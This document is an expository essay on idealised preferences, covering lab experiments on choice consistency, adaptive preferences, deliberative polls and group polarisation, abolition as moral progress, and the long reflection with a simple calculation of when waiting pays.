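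Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a version of this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. The subjects first considered six axioms, or rules of consistent choice, such as transitivity, which rules out circular preferences like the gin drinker's. For each rule, they decided, with real money at stake, whether to have choices made for them according to the rule or to choose for themselves. About 85 percent accepted each axiom. Only about 10 percent accepted deliberately silly opposites, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A.

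The subjects then chose between lotteries that the experimenters had picked to provoke violations. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the experimenters showed the subjects each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their lottery choices, and let them change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or do nothing. In 468 conflicts with the real axioms, the subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom 47 percent of the time, dropped the axiom 13 percent of the time and left the conflict unresolved 37 percent of the time. With the silly rules, they were more likely to drop the rule (35 percent) than to change their choices (20 percent), so they weren't just obeying whatever rule they were shown.

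That reassurance doesn't hold for every axiom. In an online follow-up, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested 500 people on independence, the axiom behind Savage's puzzle. When independence conflicted with their choices, people changed the choices 31 percent of the time and dropped the axiom 24 percent of the time. For the opposite of independence, the figures were 31 and 22 percent. People with low scores on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence, while high scorers were about equally likely to do either. If clear thinking simply led people to follow the axiom, one would expect high scorers to be the ones more inclined to change their choices.

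Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a replication with 451 people. They concluded that people see their violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms. One is transitivity, and the other is that adding a third option shouldn't change which of two options a person picks. They suggested that the other four axioms may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

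Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the silly rules had made the real axioms look good by comparison. They dropped those rules and chose lotteries where people might have a sensible reason to violate an axiom. In one pair, both lotteries give a 20 percent chance of €30, but the first gives a 42 percent chance of €9 and the second only 38 percent. The first has the better overall odds, but in a fifth of the possible draws it pays nothing while the second pays €30, so someone who hates regret might choose the second. Among violations with a clear interpretation, roughly 70 percent were intentional, meaning that people kept breaking the axiom and ended up not endorsing it.

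In the experiment closest to Ruth's situation, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (*Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, 2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, with outcomes in dollars to spend each year from age 65. When a student answered two versions of the same question differently, the researchers showed both answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could then change one, both or neither. To check whether students were changing answers just because someone had asked, the researchers also asked about pairs that were already consistent.

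Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the exercise. Their inconsistent answers fell from 22.4 percent of the possible cases to 8.4 percent, and their circular preferences fell from 38.1 percent to 5.3 percent. They revised 46 percent of their inconsistent answers but only 1.9 percent of the consistent ones, so the prompt alone can't explain much of the change. They didn't become more consistent on one axiom, about whether things that could have happened but didn't should matter, and regret again seems a plausible motive.

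Benjamin and colleagues also found no systematic change in the students' average willingness to take risks, though their estimates are noisy. If this result holds up, reconsidering mostly removed random error. A planner who wants one default investment for a whole workforce might then choose a similar default whether they used people's first choices or their reconsidered ones.

These results support purification for simple inconsistencies that people can see and want to remove. They also avoid Savage's problem, because the person decides which preference to drop. But they provide very little evidence about final aims. Nobody asked the students whether they should care about a comfortable old age, and a miser and a spendthrift can both have fully consistent preferences. Hausman notes that someone who consistently sought pain and suffering would also satisfy the basic axioms.

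### Whether there is anything to recover

Infante and colleagues think that preference purification rests on a strange picture of the mind, in which each human being contains a rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that interferes with its choices. Purification is an attempt to see through the shell to those preferences. But no psychologist has found such an agent, and economists simply assume that it is rational.

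Infante and colleagues start from Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria, where customers take whichever food is at the front. Joe takes the cake when it is at the front and the fruit when the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do, but he still feels Joe's pull towards whatever is at the front. If the facts don't settle which food is better overall, Infante and colleagues can find no principle of reasoning that he would break by following that pull. So removing Joe's errors might not stop the position of the food from affecting his choice.

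If a rational person must rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference between cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. But Joe never had this preference, even a hidden one, so the cafeteria director couldn't claim to be respecting it.

Infante and colleagues accept that some corrections are fine. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, many customers fail to pick the cheapest. It is reasonable to call that a mistake because everyone can rank the tariffs by price without knowing anything about the customer's psychology. Cake and fruit can't be ranked this way. Pensions seem to fall in between. An employee who turns down an employer's matching contribution only because she misread the form is like the energy customer, while one who weighs a holiday this year against a larger income at seventy is more like Joe.

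Hausman replies, in a passage quoted by Benjamin and colleagues, that economists can attribute purified preferences to someone without believing that these preferences exist inside the person. They are an account of what matters most to a "flesh-and-blood individual", who can affirm or dispute it. On this reading, the revision experiments are a way to ask people whether the account is right. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2023) offers another defence. Some standards of rationality concern how a person reasons, and others concern whether the person's attitudes fit together. Beck argues that purification can rely on standards of fit without supposing any inner agent.

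Both replies seem to answer the charge of bad psychology. They do less to resolve SuperReasoner's difficulty, because attitudes can often be made to fit together in several ways. Hausman regards complete and consistent rankings as an idealisation that works tolerably well for limited choices, such as picking from a short list of cars. He treats preferences as evidence about welfare, so for him a gap in the ranking is a gap in that evidence. For Harsanyi, such a gap would mean there is no fact about which option is better for Joe.

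In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that policymakers should stop looking for corrected preferences and instead give people more opportunities to get what they might want, whether or not their wants are consistent, and let them choose. This works well in the cafeteria, where Joe can have either food. It helps Ruth's employer less, because the employer has to pick a default, and both defaults give Ruth the same opportunities if joining and leaving are equally easy. The approach also fits less well when people want fewer options, as when a gambler asks a casino to bar him.

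### Wants shaped by deprivation

A person's whole situation can also shape what they want. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls preferences adaptive when people stop wanting what they can't have without noticing the change, unlike a Stoic, who deliberately trains himself to want only what he can have. This is worrying for anyone who judges a society by how well it satisfies preferences, because a government could improve its score by keeping things out of reach until people stop wanting them.

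Martha Nussbaum brought the problem to development policy in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Jayamma, who worked at an Indian brick kiln where women did heavy work for less pay than men and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought that was how things were. She already knew about the pay, so telling her would have changed nothing. Nussbaum proposes judging policies mainly by a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, and giving informed desires only a supporting role.

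Suppose a woman in a poor village eats last, after her husband and sons, and says that she prefers it. What would need to change depends on her reasons. She may not know that she is anaemic, in which case a nurse can correct the preference by telling her. Or she may know, but eat last because her husband would beat her otherwise. Then she is making the best of bad options, and the options need to change. But she may also know that she is anaemic, have nothing to fear, and still believe that a good wife eats last. The nurse then has no more relevant facts to offer, and if that ideal is part of what she values for its own sake, only a change in her values would alter her preference.

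Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) warns outsiders against mistaking a woman's reasonable compromise for a sign of damaged values. Khader reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions hostile to it, and would probably change under better conditions. This definition combines an objective standard with a prediction about an idealised self, and the prediction depends on the person's living conditions as well as her knowledge.

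Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) and denies that adaptation itself is a reason to discount a preference. This seems right. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess has adapted to what is possible, and no sensible policy-maker would ignore the love of chess for that reason. If the village woman's preference deserves less weight, it must have some other fault, which an unadapted preference could have too. It might rest on ignorance or clash with other things she cares about, and the usual corrections can deal with both. If it has neither fault, a planner who makes constitutive use of informed preferences has to count it in full. A planner who wants to discount it has to say, as Nussbaum does, that some ways of living are bad for people even when they want them.

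A planner could also widen people's options first and see what they choose. This avoids guessing at anyone's corrected preferences, and Sugden could support it too. But people's preferences may stay adapted to a constraint after it is removed, as the example of the orphan in the monastery shows.

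## What group deliberation does to people's values

An outside planner can correct people's preferences, but people also correct each other's. The village woman who eats last has heard everything the nurse can tell her, but she may never have had to explain to another woman why a good wife should go hungry. Many political theorists think that having to give reasons to people who disagree can improve a person's preferences. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied the effects of deliberation by gathering strangers to discuss a public question and surveying them before and afterwards.

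### What discussion is for

In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), Jon Elster contrasts two views of politics. On the market view, voters are like shoppers, who don't have to explain what they buy. They arrive with their preferences, and politics only has to add them up. On the forum view, they have to persuade each other. A farmer who wants a subsidy can't just say that he would like the money, so he argues that it would be good for the country. Supporters of this view hope that people who keep arguing from the common good will come to care about it. Elster has doubts, because a group may agree out of conformity, and a little discussion could be worse than none even if perfect discussion would be best.

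The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the most demanding account of perfect discussion. In his ideal discourse, everyone affected by a proposed rule can take part, anyone can question any claim or voice any need, nobody threatens or deceives anybody, and only the better argument changes minds. A rule is valid if everyone it affects could accept it under these conditions. Habermas came to hold that moral rightness consists in nothing more than this, which is a constitutive use of ideal discourse. He doesn't extend it to ordinary facts, since discussion can't make a bridge safe. He also treats questions about the good life separately, saying that people answer them in light of their own history and identity. Participants in an ideal discourse might therefore conclude that no rule may require wives to eat last, without settling what the village woman should care about.

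In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, one person starts with the moral judgements she is most confident of, such as that slavery is unjust, and looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she may revise either, and she continues until they fit. The equilibrium is wide if she has also considered rival theories and the arguments for them. Rawls later described a public version, in which all citizens have done this and endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. He offered the method as a way to justify principles and declined to say whether it makes them true, so it can be used with or without that further claim.

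Real discussions last days and are far from ideal, and theorists disagree about what they can establish. *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger 2010) quotes two well-known positions. The philosopher Joshua Cohen wrote in 1989 that the common good consists of the interests, aims and ideals "that survive deliberation", which makes deliberation constitutive of the common good. The political scientist James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, wrote in 1995 that it models "what the public would think, had it a better opportunity to consider" an issue. On this view, the poll is evidence of the public's informed opinion, and a further step is needed to show what is good for the public. Someone who thinks that informed opinion *constitutes* the public good can skip that step, and may value deliberative polls for that reason.

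Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, a paper that Fishkin co-wrote, put the evidential idea into a formula. Let A be a person's attitude to a policy, from 0 for complete opposition to 1 for complete support. Let A* be their full-consideration attitude, the one they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Then the appropriateness of the actual attitude is

> α = 1 − |A − A*|

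Suppose someone supports a carbon tax at 0.3 but would support it at 0.8 after full consideration (her A*). Her attitude scores 0.5, which is one minus the distance between the two. If a weekend of discussion moves her to 0.6, it scores 0.8. Nobody can observe A*, so experiments can measure how far she moved but not whether she moved closer to it. Luskin and colleagues also assume that A* is whichever attitude best fits her own values and interests. That makes sense if discussion teaches her which policies serve those values. But if the discussion changes her values, she may have one A* before the weekend and another after it, and the formula doesn't determine which to use.

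### A deliberative poll, step by step

Europolis, a three-day deliberative poll that researchers held near Brussels before the 2009 European elections, is a fairly typical example. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders 2012) describes how it worked.

1. **Sampling.** Interviewers phoned people across the European Union, using random numbers, and asked for their views on immigration and climate change. The organisers invited 600 of them at random, and 348 came.
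2. **Briefing.** Participants received background material on both topics before they travelled.
3. **Small groups.** They talked in 25 groups with trained moderators, and interpreters let everyone speak their own language.
4. **Experts.** They then questioned specialists and politicians in sessions for all the participants.
5. **Second survey.** They answered the same questions at the end, and again in August.
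6. **Control group.** Another 729 people answered the questions in April and August without attending, which shows how much opinion would have moved anyway.

A citizens' assembly has most of the same parts as a deliberative poll, but it usually lasts longer and ends with joint recommendations. A deliberative poll doesn't ask people to agree on anything.

On a scale from 0 to 10, the participants' support for immigration rose from 5.47 in April to 5.79 in August, while the control group's went from 5.08 to 5.10. Participants' support for fighting climate change even if it hurts the economy rose from 5.87 to 6.32, while the control group's rose from 5.56 to 5.80. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, Sanders estimates that taking part raised support by a little under 0.4 of a point on each topic. The changes were small, but they were still there two months after the three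 days of discussion.

### Which way people move

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes an American event in 2021 in which participants moved much further. A nationally representative sample of 962 people discussed climate and energy by video in groups of about ten, with an AI-assisted program managing the queue of speakers. Their answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. Republican support for many climate proposals rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more, and Democrats became keener on new nuclear power stations. On the most divisive questions, a control group of 661 people showed no overall change.

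The researchers surveyed both groups again a year later, shortly before the 2022 congressional elections. Taking part had no clear overall effect on which party people wanted to control Congress. But among those who called climate the most important issue for their vote, participants were about 10 percent more likely than controls to want a Democratic Congress. Among those who thought climate unimportant, participants were 23 percent less likely to want one. There was no similar pattern for crime, which the groups hadn't discussed. The discussion seems to have helped people connect their priorities with their votes. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on policy opinions, because people rated the importance of climate after the event, so the event may have affected who was in each category.

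Some critics are suspicious of the direction of these changes. The judge Richard Posner, whom Gastil and colleagues quote, sensed "a power grab by the articulate class". Gastil and colleagues looked for a pattern in 65 survey statements on which participants in earlier deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark had significantly changed their views. On the whole, participants had moved towards cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist positions. The sample excluded statements on which views had not changed significantly, so it can't show how often deliberation has this effect.

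People may have learned things that support those positions, or the format itself may favour them. Organisers who seat everyone as equals and ask what would be good for all may prompt people to favour equality and collective solutions, whatever anyone says in the discussion. Gastil and colleagues also found that the strongest shifts were on statements of fact. This suggests that politically charged factual beliefs changed most, and that people's final aims may have changed less than the overall pattern implies.

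Maier and Bächtiger (2024), in *Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos*, distinguish two views of what deliberation should do. On the liberal view, people step back from their own position and reason from universal principles, so they should become more inclusive. On the communitarian view, good reasons are those that fit the values a community already has, so deliberation may only clarify those values. Maier and Bächtiger tested this in 2020 by asking 286 German citizens whether foreigners who had lived in Germany for at least five years should be able to vote in national elections. Participants were randomly assigned to read three arguments on each side, to read the same arguments and then reply to two comments, or to read a neutral text about voting as a control. The researchers had written the comments to look like other participants', so there was no live discussion.

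Support started at 41 out of 100. Those who wrote replies ended up about 3 points lower than the controls, which could be chance, or about 5 points lower after adjusting for background, which probably isn't. Among people who were opposed at the start, 37 percent of the repliers became more opposed, compared with 24 percent of the controls. The repliers could list more arguments for and against than the controls could, so they weren't just reacting on instinct. Many thought that a vote should come with the obligations of citizenship. The average drop is too small and uncertain to show that reasoning makes Germans more restrictive, but it is evidence against the idea that weighing both sides reliably makes people more inclusive, at least when they do it alone at a screen.

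### Like-minded groups and mixed ones

The best-known warning about group discussion is *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie. They had 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three topics and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Opinions within each group became more alike, and the gap between the cities grew.

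Psychologists call this group polarisation, and they have two main explanations for it. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments people hear support that side. People also like to be well thought of, so they move towards what the group seems to admire, and sometimes a little past it. This should trouble anyone who hopes to learn people's corrected preferences from discussion, because a moderate from Boulder might have come away with the opposite opinion if she had gone through the same steps in Colorado Springs.

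Luskin and colleagues looked for the same effect in 21 deliberative polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each group once for each issue gave them 2,601 cases. If m₁ and m₂ are a group's average attitude before and after, they define polarisation as

> P = (m₂ − m₁) × S

S is 1 if the group started above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has a P of 0.1, and so does one that goes from 0.4 to 0.3. The average P across all cases was −0.022, a tiny movement towards the middle, and only 45 percent of cases showed any polarisation. Opinions within groups became slightly more alike. Groups moved towards the views of their male, richer or better-educated members a little less than half the time. The average person's answer changed by 0.2, a fifth of the scale, so these results can't be explained by people refusing to change their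 minds.

The two sets of results are compatible because the groups were set up differently. Luskin and colleagues point out that deliberative polls assign people to groups at random, which mixes opinions, and provide balanced briefings. The moderators don't ask for a joint decision, and they discourage shows of hands. The Colorado groups were like-minded by design, which is closer to most political conversation outside experiments.

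Luskin and colleagues go further and take the absence of polarisation as a sign that participants were weighing the merits. This inference is weaker, because near-zero polarisation rules out only one kind of distortion. Suppose a slanted briefing pushed every group 0.1 towards a carbon tax. Groups that started in favour would have a P of 0.1 and groups that started against would have a P of −0.1. With equal numbers of each, the average would be zero even though the briefing had biased every group.

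Other researchers find no general rule about polarisation at all. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, cite a review of eighty studies that split about evenly between increases and decreases. They suggest measuring whether people change places. If everyone becomes slightly more favourable to a policy, the keenest person is still the keenest. If people really reconsider, some sceptics should overtake some supporters. Kendall's τ measures this by comparing every possible pair of people:

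> τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) / all pairs

Goyal and colleagues applied it to two large online polls that Meta helped run, one in 2022 about rules for virtual worlds and one in 2023 about generative AI. In the 2022 poll, 6,342 people in 32 countries took part and 6,101 served as controls. On the typical question, τ was 0.25 for participants and 0.30 for controls, and it was lower for participants on 69 of the 71 questions. Disagreement increased on 39 percent of the questions among participants but on only 3 percent among controls, so discussion didn't simply bring people's views closer together.

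Participants' τ was consistently lower than the controls', but not by much. A τ of 0.25 means that about 62 percent of pairs kept their order, and a τ of 0.30 means 65 percent did. More than a third of the controls' pairs swapped even though the controls hadn't discussed anything or read any briefing. Many people evidently have no settled opinion about virtual worlds, so there may be little for an idealising procedure to correct. Goyal and colleagues see the extra swapping among participants as a sign of genuine reconsideration, which is plausible, but confusion would cause it too.

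### Learning, persuasion and belonging

If discussion can change opinions for both good and bad reasons, it helps to know why people change. Researchers suggest that people change their minds because they learn facts, hear arguments or start to identify with the group. They also note that the apparent change sometimes comes from who agreed to attend.

An Austrian assembly gives the clearest evidence about learning and attendance. In 2024 the heiress Marlene Engelhorn gave 50 residents of Austria six weekends to discuss wealth inequality and decide how to distribute €25 million. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered study of the assembly, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses in advance. The organisers invited 10,000 people at random, and about 1,400 volunteered. An algorithm chose the members from these volunteers, partly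 at random, to match the population. The researchers could then compare members with unselected volunteers, which mainly shows the effect of the assembly, and volunteers with the general public, which shows the effect of who volunteers.

Members became more likely to know what share of Austria's wealth the richest 1 percent own. About 14 percent of the volunteers who were not selected answered correctly, and membership raised this by about 31 percentage points. The correct answer was a matter of judgement, though. The researchers counted 40 to 49 percent as right, but one of their data sources puts the share at around 30 percent.

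Being a member of the assembly made no difference to support for taxing wealth and inheritances, the central political question. On an index of support from 0 to 1, the general public averaged 0.76 and the unselected volunteers 0.93. People who already favoured such taxes were more likely to volunteer, so the members supported them much more than the public did, even though the algorithm had matched the members to the population on 35 characteristics. Anyone who compared only the members and the public might have credited this gap to deliberation.

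Members did converge on the details. Afterwards, 87 percent of them favoured a wealth tax that exempts the first €1 million, and 77 percent favoured an inheritance tax with the same exemption. Eight months later, their views were still closer together than the volunteers'. The €1 million exemption had been on the assembly's website from the beginning, so members may have found good reasons for that figure, or they may have chosen it simply because it was in front of them. Disslbacher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of information, discussion and the setting.

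The effect of argument is harder to isolate. Goyal and colleagues studied a third event, in which 617 people from American colleges discussed political and economic reforms. They used a language model to rate 6,232 statements from the transcripts. The more support people in a group expressed for a proposal, the further the group moved towards it, including members who said nothing about it. The link was stronger where speakers justified what they said, while new ideas made no detectable difference. But a statement scored highly for justification if it included examples or anecdotes, so good stories may account for part of this result. The study also had no control group, and people may have spoken in favour of a proposal because they had already changed their minds.

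Sanders tested five explanations for how participants' views changed at Europolis: who attended, how much they learned, how good they thought the discussion was, whether they moved towards their group's average, and how useful they found the experts, politicians, documents and other participants. None explained the changes. In his main test he estimated 72 possible effects and found four that were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Participants also came to feel more European and to think better of the EU, which wasn't one of the two topics. A pleasant weekend with people from all over the continent could have that effect without anyone arguing for it.

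Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026, *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*) designed an experiment to measure that kind of attachment. They ran it in Lyon in 2019, without preregistration, and most of the 240 participants were students. Each person got a random position in a group of five, from rich to poor, and privately ranked seven ways of dividing money. The most unequal option gave the richest member €26.50 and the poorest €1.50. The most equal gave everyone €11, but the total fell from €60 to €55. Most groups then had ten minutes to discuss the options in a written chat before ranking them again. Finally, the researchers put everyone into new groups with people they hadn't talked to and asked for a third ranking.

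The table shows how egalitarian the rankings were in the groups that chatted, on a scale from 0 (the least egalitarian order) to 1 (the most).

| Position | Before the chat | After the chat | With a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Poor | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Everyone | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Ferreira and colleagues reason that persuasion should last when people meet strangers, whereas attachment to their old group should no longer matter. They therefore attribute the drop from 0.71 to 0.62 to social identity. This drop is about half of the total increase, or about three-quarters among the rich. The other 65 participants learned what their group had chosen and wrote an essay alone instead of chatting. Their score rose by only 0.05, which Ferreira and colleagues attribute to comparing oneself with others. That leaves about 0.05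 for persuasion, but the data are too noisy to separate the effects of persuasion and comparison.

The middle members, who got €11 whatever happened, were the exception. They kept nearly all of their change with the new group, so persuasion seems to have worked best on people with no money at stake. The chats also contained, on average, more than five different arguments for equality and fairness in each group, but only about one for efficiency in every two groups. Nobody could say that the rich had earned their position, because the researchers had assigned it at random.

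### Which changes should count

A new opinion has the best claim to replace an old one when the person changed their mind because they learned a fact. An American who opposed a climate policy because he thought the climate wasn't changing, and then learned that it was, is like the man who put down the petrol. In the American event, people whose belief in climate change or worry about it grew also tended to move towards supporting climate action, and the link was stronger among participants than among controls. This fits the learning explanation but doesn't prove it. It also makes the result less relevant to value change, since these people may have wanted the same things for their grandchildren all along.

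Arguments can change people's final aims as well as their beliefs about means. Someone who thinks that foreigners shouldn't vote might hear about a neighbour who has paid taxes for thirty years, and come to care about fairness to people like her. Whether his new opinion deserves more weight than his old one depends on what else he heard. Velleman's objection to Brandt applies here too, because each story is only one way of representing the facts, and another speaker could have told a different one. Balanced briefings and mixed groups help, but somebody has to decide what counts as balance.

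Belonging is the most difficult case. The rich players' new generosity in Lyon looks more like loyalty to people they had talked to than a vivid sense that the poorest member was a real person who would go home with €1.50. Most idealised accounts welcome that kind of vivid imagination, but most of the generosity had gone by the next group, whose poorest member was just as real. Loyalty isn't a mistake, and a person can give more to friends than to strangers without being confused. But loyalty is a poor guide to what someone would want for strangers, and tax policy is nearly all about strangers. The third ranking is therefore probably better evidence for tax policy than the second, even though the second came straight after the discussion.

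Self-selection weakens the inference from participants to everyone else, which Fishkin's claim depends on. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* discusses a related objection from the political theorist Cristina Lafont. If participants change their minds a lot, most of the public will disagree with the result, and it isn't clear why people should defer to a discussion they weren't part of. Defenders reply that the result represents what those people would think if they had the chance to deliberate. But even if this is true, citizens who haven't heard the reasons have little reason to accept the result except trust in the organisers.

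These distinctions also matter to those who use discussion constitutively. No actual assembly is an ideal discourse, so they too can treat its results only as evidence of what an ideal discourse would produce. They then have to decide which causes of value change the ideal would allow. Habermas excludes pressure and deception, but he also expects participants to consider a rule from everyone else's point of view. It is hard to see how people could do that well without starting to care about each other.

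### Abolition and contention

Deliberative polls start with people willing to sit down together as equals. Elizabeth Anderson argues that some of the most important changes in human values happened where one side refused to. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), she looks at how Britain came to reject slavery.

Slaveholders and their allies had plenty of time to reflect, and they used it to write elaborate defences of slavery based on scripture, property rights and the supposed inferiority of Africans. Anderson thinks that people with unaccountable power over others are especially prone to moral bias, because they profit from their mistakes and can ignore anyone who complains. When such people reflect further in the same way, they tend to find better excuses. She argues that contention was mainly responsible for turning people against slavery, meaning practices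 in which people press claims against others, from argument and petitions to boycotts, strikes and revolts.

British campaigners collected hundreds of thousands of signatures and persuaded many households to stop buying slave-grown sugar. Enslaved people ran away, gave testimony and rebelled. Tens of thousands took part in the Jamaican revolt of 1831–32, and Parliament passed its abolition act in 1833. Unlike an essay, a revolt makes it riskier to ignore the people who rebel, and it is direct evidence against the claim that they are content or incapable of acting for themselves. After emancipation, people could see whether society could manage without slavery, as some had claimed it couldn't.

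Contention and reflection are hard to separate in this history. The petitions were full of arguments, and Quakers had debated the morality of slaveholding for decades before the mass campaigns. Defenders of ideal discourse can also agree with Anderson, because a discussion that excludes enslaved people is far from ideal. That reply is fair in theory, but in practice enslaved people couldn't argue their way into the discussion, because their owners denied that they had any right to join it. A random sample of Liverpool residents in 1780 would have included almost none of the people the city's ships were carrying across the Atlantic.

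Contention can also spread bad values. Segregationists in the American South marched, boycotted and rioted too, so a movement's success in changing people's minds doesn't show that it improved their values. Anderson's test is whether the change came about by correcting a bias that we have independent reason to recognise, such as the tendency of the powerful to discount complaints from those beneath them. Abolition passes because it made slaveholders and their customers answer to the people they had been ignoring, while segregationists were trying to avoid answering to anyone. Applying the test requires knowing what distorts moral judgement, but not what a perfectly informed and reflective person would want.

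## The long reflection

The long reflection is a proposal that humanity spend a long time working out what is valuable before it takes irreversible steps. Its purpose is to avoid lock-in, a state in which nobody can change some values or institutions any more. The British Parliament could abolish slavery in 1833 because two centuries of slaveholding had not made abolition impossible. Some philosophers worry that later generations might be unable to correct other mistakes, such as settling other star systems with a terrible idea of what is worth having, or giving power to a government that nobody could ever remove.

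### Safety, reflection, action

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord makes the long reflection the second of three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, then reflects, and only then sets out to achieve its potential. Existential risk is the risk of extinction, or of a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Ord describes existential security as a place where this risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security*). It has to stay low because even a small yearly risk makes disaster almost certain over a long enough time.

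The philosopher William MacAskill had already described the idea in two 2018 interviews, both quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). In one, he imagined people who had cut the risk of extinction almost to zero and become far more intelligent than we are. Perhaps 10 billion of them would debate what is valuable for 10,000 years, and would not settle other star systems in the meantime. In the other, he suggested "a million years or something". The 2019 research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, described a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation "dedicates itself to working out what is ultimately of value". Ord guesses "centuries (or more)", and *Long reflection*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, adds Wei Dai's "thousands or millions of years" from 2019.

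MacAskill defends these lengths by comparing humanity to a person choosing a career, who should spend at least a few minutes on the decision. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of its lifespan as seven hours of an eighty-year life.

Ord expects ordinary life to continue during the long reflection. He compares it to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries while people got on with their lives. MichaelA supposes that many of MacAskill's 10 billion people would contribute by keeping the economy going rather than by doing philosophy. When an interviewer asked Ord in 2020 whether the long reflection might just look like politics, he conceded that today's public debate falls far short of what he has in mind. He wants conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years, whereas the studies of group deliberation described earlier mostly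 checked whether opinions had lasted a few months.

### The argument from irreversibility

The case for waiting depends on moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is right or valuable that would remain even if we knew all the ordinary facts. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some choices ahead of us, such as how to settle other star systems, could determine most of what ever happens, and nobody could undo them.
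2. People alive now are probably badly wrong about some of the things that matter.
3. Acting on the wrong view could lose most of the value within reach.
4. Reflection would make people less wrong.
5. Waiting costs little by comparison.
6. So humanity should reflect before making those choices.

The evidence for the second premise is historical. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, yet thought slavery was justified because some people couldn't have good lives without it. *For A Deep Reflection* describes a thought experiment in which earlier societies settle the galaxy. A few hundred years ago they might have taken slavery with them, and sixty years ago segregation. Today we might take factory farming. Those earlier societies were confident that they had no such errors, so our confidence is weak evidence that we have none.

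This is good evidence that we are making serious mistakes. It is weaker evidence that we would find them by thinking for longer, since slaveholders thought about slavery for a long time and got better at defending it.

In support of the third premise, *For A Deep Reflection* gives an example from population ethics of how a slightly wrong theory can lead to a much worse world. Totalism values a population by adding up everyone's welfare. A critical-level view adds up only how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. Say the threshold is 1, and a civilisation creates a trillion people who are barely happy, with a welfare of 0.5 each. A totalist counts this as 500 billion units of good. On the critical-level view, each person is half a unit below the threshold, so the same civilisation is 500 billion units bad.

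The fourth premise doesn't require value realism. The essay compares ethics to beauty. You can think that beauty depends on people's responses and still expect someone who wants to make the universe beautiful to do better by thinking first. This is fair, but what counts as "better" then depends on how the person responds after thinking, and a different way of thinking might have led to different responses. MacAskill hopes that informed people would converge if there is a correct answer, and says that if they didn't, he would doubt that there is one.

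### What a gamble on waiting has to pay

Suppose that humanity would get 10 percent of the attainable value, on average, if it acted now, and 20 percent if it reflected first. Let v₀ and v₁ be these two shares, p the chance that something goes wrong during the reflection and humanity loses everything, and d the fraction of resources that slips away because of the delay. Then waiting is better when

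> (1 − p) × (1 − d) × v₁ > v₀

The last of these inputs, d, is tiny. The universe is expanding, so every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. The reachable region extends about 16 billion light years in every direction, and its edge comes closer by about one light year for each year we wait. When a sphere shrinks slightly, the percentage drop in its volume is about three times the percentage drop in its radius, so the yearly loss is about 3 parts in 16 billion, or roughly one in five billion.

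If we ignore d, waiting is worthwhile as long as p is below 1 − v₀/v₁, which is 50 percent here. That limit applies to the whole reflection, and the table shows how small the yearly risk must be to stay within it.

| Length of reflection | Resources lost to delay | Highest yearly risk at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 0.000006% | about 1 in 430 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | about 1 in 14,000 |
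| 1,000,000 years | 0.02% | about 1 in 1.4 million |

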